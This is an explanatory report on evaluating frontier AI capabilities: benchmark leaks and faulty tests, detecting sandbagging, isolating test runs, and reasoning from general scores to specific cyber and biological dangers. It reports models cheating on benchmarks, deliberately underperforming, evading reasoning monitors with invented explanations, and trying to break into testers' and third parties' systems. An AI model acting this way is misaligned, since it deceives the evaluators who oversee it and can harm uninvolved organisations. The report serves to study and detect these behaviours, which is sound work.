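A better approach is to close the loophole and run the task again. Anthropic did this with BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, after detecting answers that its models had reached in unintended ways. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that the model still answered 8 of 11 such questions correctly once the leaked answers were out of reach. It reports 5 of 11 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because the models got 13 of the 22 questions right on the rerun, it would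 have been wrong to count all the original answers as failures or all of them as successes. The samples are small and come from a test of web research, but they are direct evidence that a model that takes a shortcut can often do the task without it.

The corrections hardly changed the BrowseComp scores because the test has more than a thousand questions. Opus 4.6's score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Cheating affected Sol's time horizon far more because that figure depended on a few long tasks.

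### Leaked answers and faulty tests

A model that has seen a solution in training can pass without breaking any rule, and its transcript may look like honest work. An evaluator can investigate this in, for example, SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a bug and the code from before the fix, and its solution has to pass tests it cannot see.

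OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from flaws in the tests. It selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and at least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one.

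They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions that differed in some detail from the original repair. One set of tests required a function with a particular name, which the problem description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that the description had not asked for. One description covered a single bug, while its tests covered three.
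- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

These percentages amount to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, and the best models, at 80.9%, were already close to that limit. A score well above 84% would suggest that a model had guessed or remembered requirements it had not been told.

OpenAI had seen signs of this in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description did not clearly specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the parameter had appeared in a later version of the software.

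OpenAI looked for leaks more widely by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had each problem's description, solution and tests, and up to 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details it could only have remembered. A second model rated the replies, and another check made sure GPT-5 had not given the answer away in its questions. All three models could reproduce parts of some problems or solutions. For example, Gemini 3 Flash recited details of one problem and its solution when given only the problem's ID number.

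This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the material, but it does not show how many points having seen it added to their scores. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but does not say how much more likely. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Leaks and narrow tests are worse together. A skilled programmer who has never seen the original repair may fail a narrow test, while a model that has memorized the repair will pass it. The benchmark then partly measures memorization, which would put a developer that kept the problems out of its training data at a disadvantage.

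OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but soon had to withdraw the advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. In a review assisted by AI agents, OpenAI found faults in 27.4% of the 731 public tasks, while human engineers found them in 34.1%. The best model scored 80.3%. Even if it solved every sound task, 8 to 14 percentage points of that score must have come from broken ones.

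Some of those passes may be false because the tests checked too little. The engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Other passes may come from copied solutions. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

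Private tasks are the best protection against leaked answers. If a suite also has public tasks, the evaluator can compare a model's results on the two groups, as METR did for Opus 4.6, although a difference does not prove a leak. Keeping tasks private does not fix tests that are too narrow.

### Awareness of being tested

To underperform only on tests of dangerous capability, a model has to recognise them. Recent models can sometimes do this. METR observed that Sol reasoned about its test environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.6 suspected during BrowseComp that it was being tested, identified the test, found the encrypted answers online and decrypted them.

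Awareness of being tested does not by itself make a model's score too low. The model may still try its best, and Opus 4.6 used that awareness to get a right answer. The evaluator needs to know whether the model performs differently when it believes a good result will have bad consequences for it.

One way to detect deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is to give a model the same questions with and without a reason to fail. *Propensities Please* (2026) does this with questions about data analysis. The model sees each question once on its own and once after reading that the question is part of an evaluation of dangerous capability, that it has already answered 10 questions correctly, and that any model with more than 10 correct answers will have the capability removed. If the model does worse when given this reason to fail, the difference is a sign of sandbagging, and the evaluator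 does not need to know the model's true ability in advance.

This design works only if the model takes the first condition at face value. If it can tell from a question about viruses or exploits that the test is about dangerous capabilities, it might underperform in both conditions, and the comparison would not reveal it. The note is also so explicit that a model might not believe it. A drop in the score is therefore more informative than no drop.

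### Recovering an ability that a model hides

To test methods of exposing sandbagging, researchers need models whose hidden ability they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues made such models for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) by training a strong model to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. The password reveals the model's full ability, so the researchers could measure how much of that ability other methods recovered.

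Fine-tuning worked very well when the training examples were good. For tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, training on a single correct solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each contains so little information. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked others, even ones locked with a different password.

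Training on poor examples recovered less of the model's ability, however many the researchers used. When they had no good examples but could recognise a good answer, reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for better answers, often worked. It worked less well if the model's first attempts were too weak. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may therefore be unreliable for abilities that exceed those of the people writing the examples.

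These experiments tested whether researchers could recover an ability they knew was there, but an evaluator usually does not know whether a model is hiding anything. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made the exercise more realistic by setting two teams from UK AISI and its partners against each other. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless they received a password. It also gave some models odd habits to confuse the other team, which had to identify the sandbagging models.

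The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They then had another 80 hours in which they could also train the models. These were their estimates of the chance that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | What it really was | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many kinds of task | 25% | 96% |
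| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Random guessing would have got two or three right on average. After the first phase, they were confident that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy.

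The auditors could not tell from transcripts that Cedar was sandbagging, because it had learned to imitate a real weaker model and its mistakes looked honest. Yew's mistakes were honest, but the auditors expected more from a model of its apparent size and became suspicious. Prompts did not separate honest models from sandbagging ones either, since some honest models improved as much as the sandbagging ones. Probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, gave a strong signal for Cedar, but they also reacted to double negatives, and the auditors did not trust them enough to rely on them.

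Training was much more effective. The auditors took one transcript of a stronger model solving a problem from the test, trained the suspect model on it repeatedly, and ran the test again. Cedar then did better than it had with its password. The auditors ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking tasks, but a later analysis found that the same training would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

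However, Oak's password raised its score by only 13 points, so the training must have improved Oak as well as unlocking the ability it was hiding. Honest models improved too. Baobab, for example, gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, so the auditors wrongly continued to suspect it. A rise after training is therefore weak evidence that a model was sandbagging.

This matters less to an evaluator who only wants to know what the model can do. The score after training is closer to the model's full ability whether training removed sandbagging, made up for a poor set-up or taught the model something new. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train on examples from the test itself to remove any sandbagging, even if they haven't proved that it exists.

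The recommended training example has to come from the test in question, because training on other tasks did not reliably bring out the hidden abilities of a model that sandbagged selectively. Training a model to stop refusing requests did not help at all. An outside evaluator also needs a correct solution to a dangerous task and permission to train the model, and may have neither.

The largest doubt is whether these artificial models resemble a model that decides to underperform. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than such a model. A model that plans its sandbagging could resist training, or it could be easier to catch because it writes down its plan. The evidence that reading the plan works is mixed. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which leading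 models evaded monitors of their written reasoning 16–36% of the time by inventing false explanations.

Researchers have since tried to recover hidden abilities by changing a model's internal activity instead of training it. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that this recovered as much as fine-tuning did, with far fewer resources. But the method copies part of the activity pattern it uses from a version of the model known to be honest, and nobody yet knows how to get such a version of a real model under suspicion. For now, fine-tuning on good examples has the best experimental support.

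### Isolating the runs

A model looking for shortcuts may go outside the test. UK AISI once misconfigured a cybersecurity task, leaving it with no solution. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into UK AISI's own testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that two testing organisations had found new cases of leading models trying, sometimes successfully, to compromise the systems of third parties unconnected to the tests. UK AISI alone documented 19 actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

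Before the first run, the evaluator should therefore block every outside connection that the task does not need, check that the block works, and set an alert for attempts to get round it. Blocking the internet also keeps a model from looking up the answers. The evaluator should also confirm that each task has a solution, because failing an impossible task does not show a lack of ability, and such a task may lead a model that keeps trying to look for a solution outside the test environment.

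## Judging a specific danger from a general score

A general score says nothing about a specific danger until an evaluator adds other premises to it. The resulting argument usually takes one of four forms:

| Argument | What it needs besides the score | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| The model is too weak at long tasks to carry out the threat | A threat that demands long and difficult work, and a test that did not understate the model's ability | The model cannot carry out this threat by itself |
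| The model is no more capable than one already judged acceptable | A sound judgement about the older model, similar strengths in both, and the same safeguards and access | The new model adds little risk |
| The model lies on the trend | A steady trend, and evidence that models on it are still short of the dangerous level | No sudden jump has made earlier judgements out of date |
| The model has passed a general level | A level set in advance, well below the dangerous one | Further tests or precautions |

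None of these arguments shows that a model is dangerous. Someone who wants to cause severe harm needs several things at once, such as technical skill, specialised knowledge, materials, and a way to avoid getting caught. The plan fails if the model's general ability is far too low for its part of the work, but even with a capable enough model, it may still fail because the person lacks something else they need.

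Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models can carry out a particular attack. Suppose also that 95 of these score above 150 on a general index, as do 270 of the 900 models that cannot carry it out. Of the 635 models that score below 150, only 5 (0.8%) can carry out the attack, so a low score almost rules it out. Of the 365 that score above 150, 95 (26%) can, so a model with a high score still probably cannot.

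The 0.8% figure assumes that few of the capable models are specialised. If 40 of the 100 capable models were specialists with low general scores, a model scoring below 150 would have a 6% chance of being able to carry out the attack. Using a low general score to rule out a threat is therefore safest when the threat requires broad ability.

### Too weak at long tasks

In late 2025, METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for two threats that do require broad ability. One was AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast. The other was rogue replication, in which a model acquires the resources to run independently of people and resists shutdown. Both could do harm inside a company before it releases a model, so METR also considered what OpenAI might develop over the next six months.

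METR measured a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, then looked for reasons the estimate might be far too low. Counting the model's cheating as success raised it only to 3 hours 50 minutes. Two other scaffolds seemed to do worse than METR's own, and using more than 5 million tokens per attempt added little.

Next, METR projected the horizon forward, using a range of growth rates from OpenAI's earlier models. It started the projection about two months early, in case OpenAI already had an equally capable model in-house by then. The worst case was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the measured value. METR believed most other ways of extrapolating the trend would give less than 20 hours.

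Finally, METR compared a 20-hour horizon with what the threats require. A model with that horizon would still fail about half the time at tasks such as rebuilding a video game by interacting with it. It would probably reach 80% success only on tasks about a quarter as long. METR argued that making researchers ten times as fast would take almost complete automation, because checking and correcting a model's code often takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. Rogue replication would require a very reliable model, since law enforcement and fraud investigators would be trying to stop it. METR had also found that agents usually do worse in messy real settings than on its tasks.

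This is a good argument because the gap between the measurement and the threat was so large that an error of a factor of two would not have changed the conclusion. But METR relied on several assurances from OpenAI that it did not verify, including that OpenAI had not suppressed relevant abilities and had shared any methods known to improve performance drastically. METR also said it could not rule out a break in the trend.

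The gap soon narrowed. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, discusses METR's May 2026 graph, on which the best model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had reached 16 hours. That exceeds METR's worst case for April. The result shows how quickly such a conclusion can become outdated, though it does not refute the projection, because the projection covered only OpenAI's models and METR had revised its tasks in between.

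The argument also applies only to threats in which the model carries out most of the work itself. A person planning an attack may need help with a single ten-minute step, and a model with a short time horizon could provide it. METR did not assess misuse or chemical and biological weapons, so its finding of low risk does not cover them.

### On the trend

METR also based its conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on its earlier finding that small advances on GPT-5 were unlikely to create either threat. The new model was a small advance, with a time horizon between the values that a seven-month and a four-month doubling time would predict.

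The trend contributed little to that judgement. METR learned from it that nothing unusual had happened, but the evidence about danger came from the earlier assessment and the comparison with the two threats. A steady trend will eventually reach a dangerous level, so each time a model is found to be on trend, evaluators need a new estimate of how far away that level is.

METR relied more heavily on the trend in June 2026, when cheating prevented it from getting a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol. From the trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, METR concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

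The conclusion is reasonable because full automation requires so much capability that a rough estimate can be enough to rule it out. The evidence is still weaker than a measurement. The scores came from the company whose model METR was assessing, and a trend describes typical new models, while evaluators test new models largely to find atypical ones. The same evidence could not have ruled out a more modest danger, such as a large improvement in one kind of hacking.

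### No more capable than an accepted model

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026) gives an example of the argument by comparison. Anthropic had judged that Claude Fable 5, its most capable model open to everyone, posed a very low risk of causing serious harm through its own misaligned actions. It found that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and had no new worrying tendencies. Opus 5's ability to act covertly did not make Anthropic less confident either, so it judged the risk from Opus 5 to be very low too.

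General ability is relevant here, because a model pursuing its own aims would need to be good at many things. It is a poorer guide to narrower dangers. Anthropic has its own version of Epoch AI's capability index, which also uses private benchmarks. On this index, Opus 5 scored about the same as Mythos 5, the restricted counterpart of Fable 5, but the two models differed greatly in their ability to write exploits:

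| Test | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's general index | 162.1 (95% interval 158.0 to 167.3) | 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4) |
| Open-source software targets on which the model made some progress | 79.4% | 80% |
| Complete exploits on those targets | 4 | 13 |
| Working exploits for known Firefox flaws, in 250 attempts | 131 | 221 |
| Multi-stage attacks completed (CyScenarioBench) | 33.7% | 47.0% |

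In this case, the general score made Opus 5 look more capable of cyberattacks than it was, which is the safer mistake. The opposite could easily have happened if Anthropic had accepted Opus 5 first and then compared Mythos 5 with it. The index would have shown that the two models had about the same ability, and someone who relied on it alone would have missed that Mythos 5 produced working Firefox exploits 1.7 times as often as Opus 5.

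The two models' safeguards also have to match. Anthropic gave Opus 5 most of the same cybersecurity safeguards as Fable 5, but let all Opus 5 users search source code for flaws, which Fable 5 blocked. Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws, so the change made a strong ability available to more people. Anthropic defends the change by arguing that access to source code mainly helps defenders. That may be right, but the comparison with Fable 5 does not support it.

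In May 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 was no more capable than Mythos Preview, and that catastrophic risks from releasing it remained low given the safeguards in place. But Mythos Preview had been released only to selected organisations, while many more people can use Opus 4.8. The comparison therefore offers limited reassurance, and the conclusion that risks remained low depended heavily on the safeguards.

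A judgement about the reference model can also change. In its later system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported greater uncertainty after models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. When a developer becomes less sure about a model it has accepted, it should also review every model it accepted by comparison with that one.

### A general index as a sign of faster AI research

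Anthropic has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. A general index suits this danger better than most, because faster research should eventually appear as faster growth in the capabilities of new models. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic used its index to look for such a change:

1. Keep only the Anthropic models that set a new high on the index when they came out.
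2. Choose a date at which progress might have sped up, and fit one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones.
3. Divide the later slope by the earlier one.
4. Repeat this with two other dates.

The later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on the date. The range is wide because only a few models lie on the line and Mythos Preview's score was uncertain. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model, so they did little to narrow down its score. Anthropic also warned that a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could make the model look stronger or weaker.

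Anthropic's test for dramatic acceleration was whether AI had doubled the pace of progress. Most of the range lies above 2, so the index gave cause for concern. Anthropic still concluded, for four reasons, that AI had not doubled the pace.

The most direct evidence came from interviews, in which the people responsible for the gains said they had made them without significant help from AI. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic kept the research details confidential, though it gave external reviewers more information.

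Anthropic also pointed out that the index is backward-looking. A jump in Mythos Preview's score could reflect help from older models, but it could not show how much Mythos Preview would speed up work on its successors. This is a fair defence of the conclusion, but it is also a serious limitation of the method, because an evaluator who waits for the slope to change will learn about a model's effect on research only after the next models exist.

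The third reason was that progress does not speed up in proportion to staff productivity, since research also needs computing power. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times that gain, or about 40 times. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, the exponent is ln 2 ÷ ln 40 ≈ 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by a factor of only 4^0.19 ≈ 1.3. The exponent is very hard to measure, however, and if it were 0.5, the same fourfold gain would double the pace.

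Staff made several early claims that Mythos Preview had produced a major research result by itself. When Anthropic looked into these claims, it found that each contribution was smaller than, or different from, what staff had described. Anthropic acknowledges that it checked only the positive claims, so it may have missed contributions that nobody reported.

These reasons make the conclusion plausible, but Anthropic was less confident in it than it had been for any earlier model. The index was useful because it prompted the investigation, but it could not show what caused the faster progress, which is what the threshold depends on.

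### Past a general level

Crossing a general capability level can justify precautions even when nobody has shown that a model is dangerous. For example, a model crosses Anthropic's CB-1 threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain or make known kinds of these weapons and use them to cause potentially catastrophic damage.

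Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model crosses this threshold. It treats Opus 5 as crossing it because Opus 5 is broadly more capable than earlier models, such as Sonnet 4.6, that it already treated this way. The safeguards for Opus 5 therefore include software that monitors conversations in real time, limits on who can get exemptions, and protection against theft of the model.

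The argument works because a false alarm does relatively little harm. If Opus 5 does not cross CB-1, Anthropic has spent money and inconvenienced some legitimate scientists. The same evidence would not justify telling a government that Opus 5 enables a science graduate to build a biological weapon, because broad ability does not show what the graduate could do with the model's help.

### Claude Mythos Preview

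Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, soon became a difficult case for anyone relying on general scores. Marcus argued in May that the model was "not actually far off trend" on Epoch AI's general index, citing a graph by the writer Ramez Naam. Epoch AI found that the best score on this index had risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length.

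Tests of cyberattacks gave a very different impression. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that models' time horizons on cybersecurity tasks were doubling roughly every eight months, which means growing by a factor of 2.8 in a year. By February 2026, the institute had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or a factor of 5.9 in a year. According to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were both substantially above either trend.

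It is hard to say how far above trend Mythos Preview is, because the suite has only six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and few of those have measured human times. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the suite could not measure the limit of its ability. It is more certain that the model is above trend. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one earlier model was left out, and Epoch AI's cyber index also put Mythos Preview ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

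UK AISI also tested the model on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model has to attack from start to finish. The range, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to finish the range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

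A newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier version. With so few attempts, that rise could easily be chance. But the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial network that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI found that confusion between the versions had misled people comparing Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5. Some early benchmark results came from a weaker version, which was about level with GPT-5.5, rather than the one Anthropic gave to outside organisations. Any score, general or specific, should therefore be reported with the exact version of the model.

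Mythos Preview was close to the general trend, which did not show that its ability to attack computers had risen much faster than expected, or that it could now link 32 steps into a complete attack on a weakly defended network. Completing the attack matters more for danger than a rise in an average score, because a partial attack may do little damage.

The general score is still useful. Marcus was arguing against panic over the pace of AI as a whole, and a small departure from the general trend is relevant to that. The departure may not have been small, however. On Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos Preview appeared to be above the trend for the company's own models, although with wide error bars. Even if it was only on the trend, it was one of the most capable general models, so a developer that gives specialised tests to every model near the top of a general index would have tested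 it.

Results from Opus 5 also support using the general score. Anthropic did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, yet an early version finished The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts. On a newer range with some basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, further than any other model had. UK AISI judged that Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview were about equally good at attacking small, weakly protected networks. That judgement fits the similar general scores of Opus 5 and Mythos 5 rather than the large gap between them in writing exploits.

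Two danger tests in the same field can rank models differently, because attackers need different skills for different attacks. Epoch AI found strong evidence that Mythos Preview was a leap in writing exploits, but was less sure that it was a leap in finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded among 21 notable organisations in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. Some of that increase could have come from spending, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models. In the heavily tested software library curl, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

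### What a danger test adds

CSIS recommends that a danger test specify the harm, the person causing it and the obstacle that the model removes. UK AISI's range meets much of this standard. The harm is the takeover of a small company's network, the attacker already has access to the network, and the obstacle is completing a long series of linked steps. Unlike general scores, the results also come with a list of what the institute did not test. Its ranges have no active defenders, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results do not show whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

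Anthropic's biology thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, cover different dangers. CB-1 concerns known weapons and people with basic training, while CB-2 concerns new weapons and a well-funded team. A model crosses CB-2 if the team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit, for work that includes designing, testing and spreading the weapon. A single biology score could not show which of these groups a model would help.

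Anthropic ran five automated tests on Opus 5. For each, it had set a level that it would consider notable:

| Threshold | Test | Notable level | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | Two long virology tasks | 0.80 | 0.802 and 0.872 |
| CB-1 | Virology questions with images | Experts' average, 0.221 | 0.59 |
| CB-1 | Designing DNA that gets past the screening used by DNA suppliers | Success for all 10 target pathogens | 7 of 10 |
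| CB-2 | Predicting and designing RNA sequences | 75th percentile of 57 specialists | Above it |
| CB-2 | Predicting which modified virus shells will assemble | Score of a specialised protein model | Above it |

Opus 5 passed the notable level on four of the five, but Anthropic still concluded that it did not cross CB-2. That conclusion is consistent with the scores because Anthropic describes the two CB-2 tests as measuring abilities that are necessary for the danger but not sufficient. Failing the tests could have ruled out CB-2, but since Opus 5 passed, Anthropic needed other evidence.

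That evidence came from a small experiment in which models had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan the design of 30 proteins. The proteins had to bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered 30 ranked designs. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs on its first attempt and none on its second, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work.

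The experiment resembles real research much more closely than the short tests do, and it revealed a weakness they missed. But one run of Mythos 5 and two of Opus 5 are very little evidence. A better prompt or scaffold might also fix the endless checking, so a determined user might get more from the model than Anthropic did.

Anthropic did not run uplift trials or have experts test Opus 5 by hand, because it judged that the model did not advance beyond Mythos 5. On the automated tests, however, Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 and sometimes slightly better. Such close results are a reason to want a trial with people, and the case for skipping one rested heavily on those three runs.

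Danger tests can also become too easy. Anthropic used to rely on a set of automated research tasks to rule out that a model could greatly speed up AI research. Opus 5 exceeded the top human thresholds on all but two of the tasks, so Anthropic no longer uses the set as evidence that a model lacks this ability. For Opus 5, it relied mainly on its employees' experience that the model was not close to replacing them. Their experience covers far more kinds of work than a test does, but it is hard for outsiders to check.

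*FUSE*, the framework published in September 2026, addresses a different weakness, which is that a single danger score can hide how a model fails. *FUSE* gives each model a profile with four entries:

- **Knowledge:** how well the model answers multiple-choice questions about a hazardous subject
- **Defence:** how well it holds out when another model tries to persuade it over several turns
- **Non-compliance rate:** the share of harmful requests that do not produce a compliant answer
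- **Severity:** how useful the answers would be for causing harm when the model does comply

Readers need to consider the last two entries together. Suppose one model blocks 90% of harmful requests and its answers to the rest have a severity of 80 out of 100, while a second model blocks 50% and its answers have a severity of 40. The average severity per request is 8 for the first and 20 for the second, so the second is worse on average, but a single answer from the first could do more damage. An attacker who can keep trying may care only about the most useful answer.

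Across 12 commercial models released over 41 months, knowledge of hazardous chemistry and biology rose within every model family. Defence improved in only some families and differed greatly between models with similar knowledge. Severity hardly changed. A general score would probably have tracked the rise in knowledge but missed most of what happened to defence and severity.

The correlations among knowledge, defence and severity ranged from 0.33 to 0.56. These values are imprecise because they come from only 12 models, but they are good enough to show that knowledge is an unreliable substitute for the other two.

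The profile is also better for ranking models than for measuring how dangerous each one is. A language model scored the answers and ranked the models in roughly the same order as three human experts. But on a 100-point scale, its scores were 24 points higher than theirs for defence and 18 points higher for severity. The framework also leaves out laboratory work and long tasks by agents. It counts defence as part of a model's dangerous capability, but users of open models can often remove the safeguards, and then they are limited only by what the model knows and can do.

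## Estimating what a determined user could get from the model

Users can get more or less capability from a model than its measured score indicates. Someone with more money, more patience or a better scaffold than the evaluator may get more. Someone who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, or who has to carry out the model's instructions by hand, may get much less.

An evaluator can estimate the difference in four steps:

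1. Name the user, including their skill, money, time and access to the model, and what a failed attempt would cost them.
2. List what that user could change about the test set-up, and what the evaluator had that the user lacks.
3. Estimate the effect of each difference, by experiment where possible.
4. State the margin that remains between the result and the level at which the harm becomes feasible.

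These are the differences that matter most often:

| Difference from the test | Users affected | Effect | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More attempts | Anyone who can recognise success and afford to fail | Up | Success rate per attempt on each task |
| Larger budget | Anyone with money | Up | Success rate at several budgets |
| Better scaffold | Skilled programmers at first, then anyone who copies their work | Up | Try several scaffolds and allow for later ones |
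| Fine-tuning | Skilled teams that have the model's weights | Up | Fine-tune a copy |
| Safeguards | Mainly users of closed models | Down, unless the safeguards fail | Test with and without them |
| Trouble judging or applying the answers | Mainly novices | Down | Trials with people |
| Output that needs repair | Users who cannot repair it | Down | Expert review of the output |

### Repeated attempts

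Most evaluators give a model a few attempts at each task, but a determined user can keep going. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts follows the same formula as for rewordings of a question:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Fourteen attempts are enough for a better than even chance.

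An evaluator should apply the formula to each task separately and average the results. A model that always solves one task in twenty and never solves the rest also averages 5%, but 50 attempts would not raise its score.

The user also has to recognise success, which is usually easier with an exploit than with a laboratory plan. If each plan has a 5% chance of being right, a user who generates 50 and picks one at random still has only a 5% chance. With a check that accepts every correct plan but also 10% of the wrong ones, the first plan to pass has a 34% chance of being right (0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.095)).

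Failures must also cost little. Suppose each failure carries a chance d of getting the user caught, which ends the attack. If the user keeps trying until one or the other happens, the chance of success is:

p ÷ (p + (1 − p)d)

With p at 5%, this is 51% if one failure in twenty gets the user caught, and 21% if one in five does.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) estimated the effect of repeated attempts for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. They extended a curve fitted to their results and calculated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. They thought a well-resourced group might manage this offline, for example when searching public code for flaws. On a live system, needing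 so many attempts would probably deter anyone trying to stay hidden.

They also tried asking the model many times and taking its most common reply, as a substitute for recognising the right answer. This did not improve results on multiple-choice questions about practical biology.

Small samples can easily hide a low success rate. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten attempts in a row. An evaluator who sees ten failures in ten attempts can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 26%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 5% takes 59 failures in a row.

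### Larger budgets and later scaffolds

Raising the token limit often raises the score, so the evaluator should ask how much the named user could spend. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026, the open model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. A criminal group could easily afford that, but an evaluator with a limit of $10 per attempt might have recorded a failure.

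Prices also determine how many attempts a user can make. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one 100-million-token run on a simulated network at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two being open models. Fifty runs would cost about $4,250, $2,300 and $60. DeepSeek V4-Pro was the weakest of the three on this test, but a low price can partly make up for a low success rate if failures do the user no harm.

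Better scaffolds are harder to allow for, because some do not exist when the evaluator runs the test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques that improve a model after its initial training. To compare gains on different benchmarks, it converts each into a compute-equivalent gain. If adding a tool improves a model's performance as much as training it with five times the compute would, the gain is 5.

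| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training computation | Running cost, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to use a web browser | More than 13 | About 0.01% | 1 |
| Training it to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting it to reason step by step | More than 9 | None | 10 |
| Running it as an agent that learns from its mistakes | More than 10 | None | About 80 |
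| Generating 100 solutions and choosing the best with a second model | More than 26 | About 0.05% | 200 |

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues cited an estimate that the computation used to train GPT-4 cost $50 million. At that price, 1% is $500,000 and 0.01% is $5,000, so many more people could afford to improve such a model than to train one.

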